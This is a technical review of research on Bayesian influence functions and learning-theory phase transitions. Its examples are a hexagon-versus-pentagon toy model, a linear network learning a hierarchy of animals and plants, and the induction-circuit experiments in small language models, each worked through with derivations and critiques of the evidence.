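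The formula omits smaller terms, but the trade-off behind it is exact. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) writes the free energy as the average total loss under the posterior plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. A solution that requires very particular weights makes the posterior diverge further from the prior, so it must have a lower loss to reach the same free energy.

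### When the posterior switches

Suppose the accurate solution has an average loss 0.01 lower than the simple one and an LLC 20 higher. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log-odds in favour of the accurate solution:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accurate})}{P(\text{simple})}\approx 0.01\,n-20\log n.$$

The gain from lower loss grows in proportion to $n$, while the penalty for complexity grows only in proportion to $\log n$. The two balance when $n/\log n=2{,}000$, at about 19,800 samples.

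| Samples | Gain from lower loss | Penalty for complexity | Probability of the accurate solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | Practically zero |
| 19,300 | 193 | 197.4 | 1% |
| 19,800 | 198 | 197.9 | 53% |
| 20,300 | 203 | 198.4 | 99% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 212 | Practically 100% |

The probability goes from 1% to 99% within about 1,000 samples, a twentieth of the data seen by then. This switch is a Bayesian phase transition. If the two solutions had the same loss, the posterior would put more weight on the one with the lower LLC, which matters for the later experiments on bracket sequences.

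*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested a prediction of this kind on a network with only 18 weights. Each input is a list of six numbers, all but one of them zero. The network compresses the list to two numbers and then tries to restore it. In one solution, the network represents five of the six numbers as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon and ignores the sixth. In another, it represents all six as arrows pointing to the corners of a hexagon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5.

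Chen and colleagues predicted that the switch from pentagon to hexagon would happen at 601 samples. When they sampled the full posterior on ten data sets of each size, they found the switch between 600 and 700. Their prediction includes a constant for the prior, which favours the pentagon because its weights are smaller. Without this constant, the formula would put the switch near 445. The terms that the short formula omits can therefore matter a lot in small data sets. In the example with 19,800 samples, the same constant would delay the switch by only about 300 samples.

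### Splitting the covariance

The BIF is the negative of a covariance over draws from the posterior. During a switch, some draws come from the simple solution and some from the accurate one, and this mixture adds to the covariance.

Let $r$ be the probability of the accurate solution $A$, and $1-r$ that of the simple solution $S$. Write $\mu_{i,A}$ for the average loss on sample $i$ among draws from $A$, and $C_A$ for the covariance of the losses on $i$ and $j$ among those draws. By the definition of covariance, the average product of the two losses within $A$ is $C_A+\mu_{i,A}\,\mu_{j,A}$, and the same holds for $S$. Averaging over both solutions gives

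$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\ell_j]=(1-r)(C_S+\mu_{i,S}\,\mu_{j,S})+r\,(C_A+\mu_{i,A}\,\mu_{j,A}).$$

The overall average loss on $i$ is $(1-r)\mu_{i,S}+r\mu_{i,A}$, and likewise for $j$. Subtracting the product of these two averages and collecting terms leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\underbrace{(1-r)\,C_S+r\,C_A}_{\text{within solutions}}+\underbrace{r(1-r)\,(\mu_{i,S}-\mu_{i,A})(\mu_{j,S}-\mu_{j,A})}_{\text{between solutions}}.$$

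The factor $r(1-r)$ is nearly zero when one solution dominates and peaks at one quarter when the split is even. Suppose the covariance is −0.2 within each solution, and the accurate solution lowers the loss by 1.5 on sample $i$ and 2.0 on sample $j$, so the product of these gaps is 3.

| Probability of the accurate solution | Within solutions | Between solutions | Total covariance | BIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
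| 1% | −0.2 | 0.03 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| 7% | −0.2 | 0.20 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 50% | −0.2 | 0.75 | +0.55 | −0.55 |
| 93% | −0.2 | 0.20 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 99% | −0.2 | 0.03 | −0.17 | +0.17 |

Sample $i$ harms $j$ before the switch, helps it during the switch, and harms it again afterwards. With the losses and LLCs from the earlier example, $i$ would help $j$ only when the number of samples is between about 19,500 and 20,070.

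The between-solution term arises because giving a sample more importance also changes the odds between the solutions. The accurate solution has a loss 1.5 lower on sample $i$, so raising that sample's importance raises the log-odds of the accurate solution at a rate of 1.5. At an even split, the probability of this solution then rises at a rate of $\tfrac14\times1.5=0.375$. Each unit of probability shifted to it lowers the average loss on $j$ by 2.0, so that loss changes at a rate of −0.75. When one solution holds 99% of the probability, the same change in importance shifts the probability at a rate of only 0.015.

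### The two predictions

Lee and colleagues draw two predictions from this split. The first is that influence can change sign. The change can be temporary, as in the table, or lasting if two samples help each other within the simple solution but harm each other within the accurate one.

The second prediction is that influence can peak at a transition. Lee and colleagues say that this happens "under some conditions", and the formula gives these conditions. The total has a peak or a trough partway through the switch only if the change in the within-solution covariance, $C_A-C_S$, is smaller in size than the product of the two gaps. In the example, that covariance would have to change by 3 or more to remove the peak. If the two samples' losses each differed by only 0.1 between the solutions, a change of 0.01 would be enough. When $C_A$ and $C_S$ differ, the peak also moves away from the even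 split.

Lee and colleagues add that the largest peaks occur for the samples on which the two solutions disagree most. The gaps can have opposite signs, as they do for "Dursleys" and "Potter" in the Harry Potter passage, so each of these two tokens should appear to harm the other at a switch. Two tokens that both improve or both get worse should appear to help each other.

The claim also fits the raw covariance better than the normalised BIF, which Lee and colleagues use for language models. Suppose the losses on two samples each have a variance of 0.1 within each solution and do not covary there. If both gaps are 2, the covariance at an even split is 1 and the correlation is 0.91. If both gaps are 4, the covariance rises to 4 but the correlation only to 0.98. Two samples with gaps of 0.5 also reach a correlation of 0.98 if their within-solution variance is 0.001. A ranking by normalised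 influence can put samples with small, very consistent changes above samples on which the solutions disagree far more.

### Gradient descent does not sample from a posterior

A Bayesian phase transition happens as the number of samples grows, but a training run follows a single set of weights from step to step, so it is never split evenly between two solutions. The derivation also does not predict at which step a switch should appear.

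To compare the two processes, Chen and colleagues trained their small network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 samples, starting near a high-loss solution with four corners to make transitions easier to see. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched polygon solutions they had already classified, and the estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped to the next plateau. The same family of solutions therefore shaped both the posterior and the training runs.

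The switches themselves matched less well. Chen and colleagues never saw the change from pentagon to hexagon during training, although it was the clearest switch in the posterior. They suggest the change may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. The posterior's probability can shift directly to a distant region, but gradient descent has to move the parameters there step by step, and a barrier of high loss may block the way.

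Chen and colleagues conclude that neither kind of transition has to accompany the other. They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, in which each transition in training corresponds to a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions. Their free energy curves supported this for most of the transitions they observed. The evidence was inconclusive for two, because the predicted switch came at such small sample sizes that minor errors in the LLC or the constants could remove it. Lee and colleagues need to infer a pair of competing solutions from an observed transition. The hypothesis supports that inference, but it does not guarantee that the posterior is evenly split between the two solutions when training switches between them.

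Some attempts to connect gradient descent with Bayesian learning rely on assumptions that neural networks violate. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that one well-known derivation treats every minimum as a quadratic bowl, which rules out the flat directions that make a model singular. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that the noise in SGLD pulls weights towards more singular regions, much as the posterior favours them. But this result is about SGLD, and the paper notes that networks with non-analytic activation functions would need a separate theory. ReLU, a common activation function, is non-analytic because it has a sharp corner at zero.

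Saddle points, where some directions still lead downhill, cause another difficulty. Lee and colleagues first test their predictions on a deep linear network, which spends long stretches of training near saddles. Levine explains that the LLC is not properly defined at a saddle, because the volume of nearby weights that do at least as well as the saddle does not shrink to zero. Finding a suitable replacement is an open problem.

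Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the main theoretical gap in their work is the unproven link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Wang and Murfet also treat this link as unproven, but they count their own retraining experiments as evidence for it. Because of this gap, Lee and colleagues use the theory only to make predictions, which they then test in networks trained in the ordinary way. This is sensible, but a peak supports the two-solution account only if simpler explanations would not predict it as well.

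### A sampler held near one checkpoint

The derivation also assumes that the draws come from both solutions, but Lee and colleagues use a localised posterior, which favours weights near one checkpoint. It lowers the log-odds of a solution at distance $D$ from that checkpoint by $\gamma D^2/2$. With $\gamma=500$, the lower of the two values they used for Pythia-14M, the reduction is 250 at distance 1. With $n\beta=1{,}024$, an average loss 0.01 lower raises the log-odds by only about 10. Ignoring differences in volume, a second solution with that advantage would have to lie within about 0.2 of the checkpoint to be at least as likely as the first. Spread evenly over 14 million weights, that distance is a change of about 0.00005 in each. A transition that builds new attention heads almost certainly moves the weights further. The sampling runs were also short, with four chains of 200 steps, which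 leaves little time to cross a barrier between solutions.

If the sampler never reaches the second solution, the between-solution term is zero, and any peak must come from the covariance near the checkpoint. The two-weight network shows how this can happen. Let $u=ab$ be the product of its weights, which training raises from near 0 to the target of 1, with the two weights equal throughout. When the pull is strong, the draws form a small round cloud around the checkpoint, and the variance of the loss is approximately the squared length of the gradient divided by $\gamma$:

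$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell)\approx\frac{2u(1-u)^2}{\gamma}.$$

This is close to zero at the start, when the weights are too small to have much effect, and at the end, when no error remains. It peaks at $u=\tfrac13$, so the sample's influence on itself is greatest partway through learning, even though the sampler has visited only one small neighbourhood.

Retraining can show that such peaks are real effects of the data, as it does in Lee and colleagues' linear network, but it does not show that two solutions were competing. If removing a sample only delays a sudden drop in loss, the difference between the two runs will also peak during the drop. For example, if the loss on another sample falls steadily from 2 to 0 over 200 steps, and the removal delays this fall by 100 steps, the losses in the two runs differ by up to 1 while either is falling and are equal before and after.

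The losses recorded during sampling could help tell these explanations apart. If the draws came from both solutions, the losses on a sample with a gap of 1.5 would form two groups about 1.5 apart, as long as the losses within each solution varied by much less than that. If the losses formed only one group at the peak, the between-solution term would be an unlikely cause.

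## A linear network that learns a hierarchy of animals and plants

Lee and colleagues first tested their two predictions, changes of sign and peaks, on a network with only eight training samples, few enough to retrain it without each one in turn. Each sample is a living thing, and the network has to list its features when given its identity. Four are animals, two of them mammals (dog and cat) and two birds (sparrow and penguin). The other four, including a pine, are plants.

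The input is a list of eight numbers, with a one in the item's position and zeros elsewhere, and the output is a list of 15 features. The network has 50 hidden units and two layers of weights. It is linear, so it only multiplies the input by one matrix and then by another. Lee and colleagues started it from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.001 and trained it for 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.005. Each epoch, or pass through the data, is a single step because every step uses all eight items.

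The task comes from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), which used such networks to study how children acquire concepts. In a smaller version with four items and seven features, every group and every item in the tree has its own feature. The same rule gives 15 features for eight items: one for living things, two for animals and plants, four for the next level down, and eight for single items. A dog then has the features "living thing", "animal", "mammal" and "dog". The calculations for the eight-item network in this section use that rule.

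### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe and colleagues arrange the training data in a table, with a row for each feature and a column for each item, then use singular value decomposition to split it into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across features. In one mode, for example, the four animals have positive values and the four plants have negative values, and the paired pattern picks out the features that distinguish animals from plants. The singular value $s$ measures how much of the table the mode accounts for.

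Each layer of the network holds one factor of a mode, and the product of the two factors is the strength $a$ with which the network has learned it. The gradient for each factor contains the other factor, so a mode that is weak in both layers grows slowly at first. If the two factors are equal, the strength obeys

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of samples. Starting from a strength $a_0$, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

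$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}.$$

The network has half learned the mode, meaning that $a=s/2$, at time

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}.$$

With a time constant of 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, a mode of strength 3 is half learned at $\ln(2{,}999)/6$, or about 1.33, and a mode of strength 1 at $\ln(999)/2$, or about 3.45. The stronger mode is 90% learned by 1.70, before the weaker one reaches 10% at about 2.4. Starting from a millionth instead of a thousandth delays the half-learned times to 2.49 and 6.91, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes the same time. Smaller starting weights therefore make the change look more abrupt relative to the wait before it.

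For the eight items, the singular values follow from the number of features that each pair shares. The dog shares four features with itself, three with the cat, two with each bird and one with each plant. Adding these numbers, each with the sign its item has in a mode's pattern, gives the square of that mode's singular value.

| Mode | Square of the singular value | Singular value | Half learned at |
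|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 4 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 15 | 3.87 | 1.07 |
| Animals against plants | 4 + 3 + 4 − 4 = 7 | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Mammals against birds | 4 + 3 − 4 = 3 | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Dog against cat | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1.00 | 3.45 |

The plants also divide into two groups, just as the animals do into mammals and birds, and there are four pairs like dog and cat, which makes eight modes in all. The network learns broad distinctions first because they involve more items and so account for more of the table.

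The order in which the network learns distinctions depends on their singular values, not on breadth itself. Saxe and colleagues constructed hierarchies in which groups at a middle level differ so sharply that the network learns to separate them before it learns the broader distinction above them. Their solution assumes a small learning rate, equal factors in the two layers and modes that do not interact at the start. Small random initial weights roughly satisfy the last two conditions, but the weights of a network that has already learned a lot do not.

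A network with only one layer of weights has no such stages. Each of its modes approaches full strength at the same relative rate and is half learned at a time of about 0.69, whatever its singular value. In this task, training it on one item would also not affect the others, because each item has its own input and so would have its own weights. In the two-layer network, all eight items share the second layer, so training on "dog" can affect "sparrow".

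### Why "dog" first helps "sparrow" and then harms it

Lee and colleagues found that "dog" helps "sparrow" while the network is learning to tell animals from plants, but harms it while the network is learning to tell mammals from birds. Early in training, "dog" affects "cat" and the birds similarly. These effects later diverge, and "dog" becomes harmful to "cat" last of all. "Dog" harms "pine" while the network is learning to tell animals from plants.

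The learning rule explains these changes. Let $e_i$ be the network's remaining error on item $i$, which is the list of correct features minus the list it predicts, and let $h_i$ be the activity of the hidden units for that item. A training step of size $\eta$ on "dog" alone changes the second layer by $\eta\,e_{\text{dog}}h_{\text{dog}}^\top$. It also changes the first layer, but only in weights that no other item uses. For a small step, the loss on "sparrow" therefore changes by

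$$\Delta\ell_{\text{sparrow}}\approx-\eta\,(e_{\text{dog}}\cdot e_{\text{sparrow}})\,(h_{\text{dog}}\cdot h_{\text{sparrow}}).$$

The last factor, the overlap in hidden activity, does not turn negative in this network as long as the modes develop in order of strength. The sign therefore depends on the overlap between the two errors. A step on "dog" also corrects "sparrow" if the network is wrong about both in the same way, but makes "sparrow" worse if it is wrong about them in opposite ways. The next table gives the overlap in errors as it would be if each mode were complete before the next one began.

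| What the network has learned | "Dog" and "cat" | "Dog" and "sparrow" | "Dog" and "pine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| What all items share | 1.125 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| Also animals against plants | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Also mammals against birds | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the network has learned what all eight items share, it predicts their average for every item. Its value for "animal" is one half, which is too low for both "dog" and "sparrow". A training step on "dog" raises this value, which also helps "sparrow", although their differences as mammal and bird cancel most of the benefit. The value is already too high for "pine", so the same step makes the prediction for "pine" worse.

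After the network has separated animals from plants, it predicts the same average for all four animals, half mammal and half bird. Its value for "mammal" is now too low for "dog" and too high for "sparrow". Because these errors have opposite signs, training on "dog" has become harmful for "sparrow". Saxe and colleagues describe the same kind of temporary error in their smaller network. For a while, it increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has learned about animals but not yet how birds differ from fish.

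At this point, "dog" still helps "cat" because the two share the error on "mammal". Once the network has separated mammals from birds, its output for each of the two mammals is half "dog" and half "cat". The remaining errors on the two items are opposite, so "dog" now harms "cat". By then, "dog" no longer affects "sparrow".

"Dog" brings the transition forward, even though it has a harmful influence on "sparrow", raising its loss just before the transition. Removing "dog" from the table of features lowers the singular value for mammals against birds from 1.73 to about 1.51 and delays the half-learned time from 2.15 to about 2.42. This loss rises because, with "dog" in the data, half of the animals are mammals, and the network gives "sparrow" a larger share of the wrong features than it would if "cat" were the only mammal.

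The network does not need "dog" for this transition either, since it can still learn to distinguish mammals from birds with one mammal and two birds. Someone who looked only at the influence of "dog" on "sparrow" might wrongly conclude that "dog" hinders learning that distinction.

### Three measures of the same influence

Lee and colleagues calculated each item's influence on the others in three ways. One was leave-one-out retraining, in which they set the item's input and target features to zero and trained the network again. The network has no bias terms, so an input of zero produces an output of zero. This matches the target, so the item has no effect on the weights.

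To calculate the influence analytically, Lee and colleagues counted one item slightly more in the table of features and worked out how the modes change. Some modes get stronger and therefore develop sooner. The patterns of the modes also shift. If the item is "dog", for example, the pattern shared by all items leans slightly towards it. Putting both changes into the formula for $a(t)$ gives the change in every item's loss at any time in training. The usual formula for the shift in patterns divides by the difference between two squared singular values, which is zero for modes of equal strength, such as the four pairs at the bottom of the tree. Lee and colleagues treated such modes as one block to avoid dividing by zero.

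The analytical curves are approximate. To imitate removing an item, Lee and colleagues reduced its importance by 10% and assumed the effect was proportional to the reduction. The derivation also changes the item's importance only in the table that links inputs to features, and still treats all items as equally important in the inputs themselves.

The third measure is the BIF, estimated at checkpoints throughout training. For "dog", all three measures gave similarly shaped curves, with the same kinds of peaks and sign changes. The other items showed the same pattern.

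Lee and colleagues also mapped each item's hidden activity during training. The eight items start close together, then separate into animals and plants, and later into smaller groups. The peaks in the harmful influence of "dog" coincide with these splits, so the second prediction, that influence is greatest as the network begins to learn a new level of the tree, also holds in this network.

The agreement between the BIF and retraining is weaker evidence than it appears in the charts, because the displayed curves use the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining. Lee and colleagues searched inverse temperatures from 10 to 10,000 (choosing 1,000), pulls towards the checkpoint from 0.01 to 1,000,000 (choosing 5,000) and step sizes from 0.0000001 to 0.01 (choosing 0.001). They judged each setting by the Pearson correlation between its curve and the retraining curve, which compares the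 curves' shapes but ignores their size. The result therefore shows that the BIF can reproduce the timing and direction of the influence in this network, but not that it gives the right magnitude.

The experiment also gives little reason to prefer the BIF to damped classical influence, which produced similar curves. Nor does it support the specific explanation that influence peaks because the posterior is split between two solutions. The analytical influence follows a single set of weights along a single path, and it still has peaks and changes of sign. The sampler settings that agreed best with retraining also keep the draws close to the checkpoint. In the limit of a very strong pull of strength $\gamma$, the BIF between two different items becomes

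$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j)\approx-\frac{(e_i\cdot e_j)(h_i\cdot h_j)}{\gamma},$$

which is the effect of a single training step, up to a constant. A sampler that never comes near a second solution could therefore produce the same changes of sign.

### Removing "dog" for 100 epochs

Leave-one-out retraining removes an item from the whole run, so a difference at epoch 6,000 may have begun much earlier. To find out when "dog" matters, Lee and colleagues removed it for only 100 epochs at a time, with starting points 200 epochs apart. For each starting point, they added up the difference in loss between the altered and normal runs during those 100 epochs.

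For "cat", there were two critical points. Removing "dog" did the most harm near epoch 3,000 and helped the most near epoch 6,000, and both times matched the extremes in the influence curve. For "sparrow", the critical point came earlier, as one would expect if "dog" and "sparrow" share only the broader category of animals.

The formula for a single step predicts roughly this timing. With the time constant and starting strength used above, the product of the two overlaps gives the following times.

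| Effect of a step on "dog" | "Sparrow" | "Cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Most helpful | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Changes from helpful to harmful | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Most harmful | 1.7 | 2.6 |

These units do not convert directly into epochs, but their ratios can be compared. The most harmful time for "cat" comes about 2.3 times as late as the most helpful one, compared with about twice as late in the experiment. In both cases, "dog" also affects "sparrow" earlier than "cat" does.

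This is direct evidence that a sample's effect depends on when the network trains on it. The evidence covers only the short term, because Lee and colleagues measured the loss during the removal and not at the end of training. A lasting effect is unlikely here, because the network has more than enough hidden units to fit all eight items exactly and "dog" returns to every training step after the 100 epochs. In the idealised theory, the network reaches the same final solution after a short removal, with slightly different timing.

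The same experiment is much harder with a language model. Every item appears in every training step of this small network, so a researcher can remove one at any time and know exactly what the network missed. A passage in a large body of text may appear in only one batch of the whole run, and removing it at any other time would change nothing. For the small network, the researcher also knows all eight items and the tree that connects them, and so can predict which distinction the network will learn next and which items it will separate. Nobody has a complete list of the distinctions to be learned from ordinary text, so researchers have to choose kinds of tokens to compare before they can measure how influence between them changes.

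## Influence between kinds of token as small language models learn to continue repeated text

For their experiments on ordinary text, Lee and colleagues took their kinds of token from the susceptibility study by Baker and colleagues. The classes describe how a token helps to structure a text, and a program assigns tokens to them by matching patterns:

- left delimiters, such as an opening bracket
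- right delimiters, such as a closing bracket
- formatting tokens, such as a newline
- parts of words
- word endings
- induction patterns

Some tokens belong to no class, and others belong to several. For example, the last piece of a surname that has already appeared in the text can be both a word ending and part of an induction pattern.

The first model was Pythia-14M. Lee and colleagues used 600 sequences of 55 tokens each from The Pile, the public text collection on which Pythia was trained. At each checkpoint they calculated the normalised BIF, here a plain correlation between losses, for every pair of tokens. The 33,000 tokens form more than half a billion pairs. For any two classes, they then averaged the correlations over all pairs with one token from each, leaving out pairs of the same token.

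Pairs of the same token would inflate the averages. A token that belongs to two classes correlates perfectly with itself, and the losses on two occurrences of "the" tend to move together because any change that makes "the" more likely in general lowers both. In this experiment, high influence means a positive correlation, so learning either class helps the model with the other.

### Induction patterns and brackets in Pythia-14M

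The influence between induction patterns has an inflection near step 128, grows until about step 30,000 and then declines. Pythia trains on 2.1 million tokens per step, so the inflection comes after about 270 million tokens and the peak after about 63 billion, out of 300 billion in total. Lee and colleagues connect this curve with the formation of the induction circuit. They take the circuit's timing from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which followed attention heads through the training of larger Pythia models. In most of those models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, or at about step 1,000.

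The two timings agree only loosely. At step 128, the model has seen about an eighth of those 2 billion tokens. In an earlier version of their paper, Lee and colleagues put the start of the rise at about step 1,000, which fits better. If the influence begins to change at step 128, the cause may be something simpler than the circuit. For example, a single attention head can learn to make any token more likely once it has appeared in the text, which would help with all induction patterns without matching predecessors.

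The peak in influence is harder to reconcile with the circuit. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads had formed by about 5 billion tokens, which corresponds to step 2,400 in Pythia, and the peak comes more than ten times later. Tigges and colleagues describe no peak in induction heads at step 30,000, but they do describe a late decline in successor heads, which continue ordered series such as the days of the week. They also find that heads often lose a function while others take it over. Their smallest model had 70 million weights, five times as many as Pythia-14M.

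The theory predicts a peak during the switch between two solutions, so a peak long after the heads have formed is weak support for it. The later decline may simply happen because, as training goes on, the model learns other ways to predict the same tokens, such as associating first names with surnames, and the tokens' losses depend less on one shared circuit. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

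The results gave more support to the prediction that influence can change sign. Very early in training, left and right delimiters had a strong positive influence on each other. This influence soon turned negative and kept falling as the model learned to tell the two classes apart. Left delimiters also came to share high influence with parts of words other than endings, but not with word endings. Right delimiters showed the reverse pattern. The influence between parts of words and left delimiters spiked later in training.

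The reversal resembles what happened to "dog" and "sparrow" in the linear network. A model that can't yet tell where brackets open and close can still learn how common brackets are, which helps with both kinds. A simple calculation shows how the sign can change. Let $b$ be the probability that the model gives to a bracket of either kind, and let $c$ be the share of it that goes to opening brackets. The losses are

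$$\ell_{\text{open}}=-\log b-\log c,\qquad \ell_{\text{close}}=-\log b-\log(1-c).$$

If $b$ and $c$ vary independently across the draws, the covariance of the two losses is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_{\text{open}},\ell_{\text{close}})=\mathrm{Var}(\log b)+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log c,\;\log(1-c)\big).$$

The first term is positive, and the second is negative because $c$ and $1-c$ move in opposite directions. Suppose $c$ is close to one half. Early in training, $b$ might vary by 10% between draws and $c$ by 0.02, which gives a correlation of about +0.72. If $b$ later varies by only 2% and $c$ by 0.05, the correlation is about −0.92. In a real model $c$ depends on the context, but the same two effects oppose each other.

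Lee and colleagues did not retrain the model with fewer delimiters or look for the heads that track brackets. The change of sign therefore describes the weights near each checkpoint, and whether training on one kind of delimiter begins to harm the other is untested. The BIF did poorly in the retraining test by Kreer and colleagues, which used the same model, and this is a reason for caution.

### Following one transition every 100 steps

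Pythia's public checkpoints are too sparse to show how abruptly influence changes. They cover steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Only two, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, fall between 2 and 5 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a new model with 14 million weights and saved it every 100 steps.

They also replaced ordinary text with synthetic sequences in which only some tokens repeat an earlier part of the sequence. They then calculated the average influence between tokens in different sequences, separately for pairs in which both tokens were repeated, neither was, or only one was. Tokens in the same sequence might correlate simply because they share a context, but repeated tokens from different sequences have little in common except that a model can predict them by looking for an earlier occurrence.

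The correlation between repeated tokens rose suddenly, peaked and then stabilized. The other two correlations stayed low throughout. The induction score of the heads that became induction heads began to rise just before the correlation between repeated tokens did, while the other heads remained inactive.

A shared circuit explains this pattern well. Before the circuit exists, no small change to the weights affects the loss on all repeated tokens at once. Once it exists, any disturbance to its heads makes all repeated tokens harder to predict, so their losses rise and fall together from one draw to the next. This remains true after the transition, so the correlation stays high. Competition between two solutions cannot explain the stable level, because its contribution disappears once one solution has taken over. At most, it could explain why the correlation briefly rose above that level.

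The correlation may lag behind the induction score because a head might already attend clearly to the right tokens while its effect on the losses is still small compared with everything else that varies. Suppose that the circuit adds a variance of $v$ to the loss on each repeated token, and that everything else adds a variance of 1 that is independent for each token. The correlation between two repeated tokens is then $v/(v+1)$, which is only 0.09 for $v=0.1$ and 0.5 for $v=1$. A head may also learn where to attend before it learns to copy the tokens it attends to, and the induction score measures only attention. Lee and colleagues saw this delay in one run and did not investigate the cause.

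Influence therefore gave no early warning of this transition. Researchers who know about induction heads can compute the induction score, which shows the transition at least as early and takes a few passes through the model instead of hundreds of draws. Influence would be more useful for a transition that nobody has described yet, because researchers can compute it from the losses on tokens alone, without knowing which heads are involved or what their attention should look like.

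Lee and colleagues designed the synthetic sequences to reveal induction, so the test does not demonstrate the discovery of an unknown transition. To find one, researchers would have to start from ordinary text, calculate the influence between many tokens at many checkpoints, and look for a group whose correlations jump together. They would then have to work out what the tokens in that group have in common. The Pythia-14M experiment comes closer to such a search, but it also used classes that the researchers had chosen beforehand.

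Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped samples whose losses fell at the same time, which takes less compute than measuring influence. Influence could add to this method, because two kinds of token may improve together for unrelated reasons. For example, a model might happen to learn about brackets and about dates in the same thousand steps. Their loss curves would look alike, but disturbing the weights behind one would leave the other unchanged, so the correlation between them would be close to zero. A high correlation is some evidence that two kinds of token depend on the same weights.

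### Extra weight in windows of 500 steps

Lee and colleagues only measured influence in these two experiments. They then changed the training itself to test whether the same kind of data has different effects at different times. They expected extra weight on induction patterns to help most when the influence between these patterns was most strongly negative.

Lee and colleagues plot influence with two opposite sign conventions, so the word "negative" can be confusing here. For the synthetic sequences they plot the correlation, so a rising curve means that the tokens increasingly help one another. For the intervention they keep the minus sign from the definition of the BIF, so the same development appears as a falling curve.

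Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps on a data set of 13 million sequences from The Pile. In each altered run, they multiplied the loss on every token in an induction pattern by four for 500 steps and trained normally for the rest of the run. A control run used the normal loss throughout. They tracked the circuit's formation by the highest induction score among the heads in the second layer.

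| Steps with extra weight | What happened to the induction heads |
|---|---|
| None | They formed at about step 7,000, and the score peaked at about 9,000 |
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | They formed late or did not become stable |
| 2,000–2,500 | They formed much as in the control run, but the score stayed high for longer after its peak |
| 3,000–3,500 | No separate result |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | The score shot up during the window, and heads formed as early as about step 5,000 |

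The number of experimental runs is unclear, because Lee and colleagues mention five but list six windows. They give no separate result for the window from step 3,000 to 3,500, so they may have listed it without running it, or "five" may be a mistake. The times of formation are also approximate, because the paper gives no threshold above which a head counts as formed. If the score rose sharply between steps 4,000 and 4,500, the earliest formation should come before step 5,000, unless the first rise did not last.

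In the control run, the BIF between induction tokens fell slowly for about 2,000 steps, then faster. Extra weight did harm before this point, had little effect near it and helped later. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model is receptive to induction patterns during a critical window. Extra weight during this window makes the circuit form faster, but at other times it can delay the circuit or prevent it from forming.

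The most interesting result is that extra weight in the early windows seems to have held the circuit back, even though it meant more training on the tokens that the circuit predicts. If the effect of the extra weight had merely faded with time, the early runs would have ended up looking like the control run. However, the runs stopped at step 15,000, only about twice as long as the circuit normally takes to form, so the early weighting may have delayed the circuit rather than prevented it.

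The experiment gives less support to the claim that the BIF predicts these effects. The BIF fell throughout the period in which Lee and colleagues intervened, while the interventions became more helpful. Any quantity that changes steadily during training, even the step number, would have put the windows in the same order. A better test would use a run in which the influence between induction patterns rises and falls more than once, or compare several kinds of token that become receptive at different times.

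They also didn't try a window after the heads had formed, so the results suggest when extra weight starts to affect the model but not when it stops. Extra weight at step 10,000 could not bring forward a circuit that formed at step 7,000, but it might strengthen the circuit or keep it from weakening after the peak at step 9,000.

The explanation for the early harm is also incomplete. Lee and colleagues say that the BIF is "more positive" in the early windows and take this as a sign of interference between induction tokens. But the BIF can be higher in early windows than in later ones and still be below zero. Only a BIF above zero would mean that more weight on one induction token raises the loss on another. If the BIF is near zero, extra weight should have little effect on the loss on other induction tokens, and the delay would need a different cause.

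Even a clearly positive BIF would not show whether one kind of token makes a structure form earlier, because the BIF measures influence on the loss on other tokens. In the linear network, "dog" made a transition happen earlier despite its harmful influence on "sparrow".

The delay could instead have come from the smaller share of weight left for other tokens. If induction patterns made up a tenth of all tokens, a weight of four would raise their share of the total weight from 10% to about 31% and cut the share of all other tokens from 90% to 69%. Early in training, the model may need those other tokens to learn common sequences or to build the previous-token heads on which the circuit depends. If so, extra weight on almost any narrow class of tokens could delay the circuit. Lee and colleagues could have tested this by giving the same extra weight to an equal number of other tokens in the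 same windows, but their only control was the run without extra weight.

### One starting point and one order of data

All the runs used the same random initialization and the same order of data, so the experiment has a single seed. Lee and colleagues present this as a strength, because any difference between two runs must then come from the extra weight.

That is correct for the runs they made. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a paper on testing attribution methods while a model acquires an ability, contrasts this design with conventional attribution, which tries to predict how a freshly initialised model would behave on average if an example were missing. When researchers fix the initial weights and the order of the data, the result depends only on how heavily each example is weighted, so they learn about one particular model. With another seed, the induction heads might form at step 6,000 or 8,000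 without any intervention, and giving examples extra weight at step 1,000 might have a smaller effect or none.

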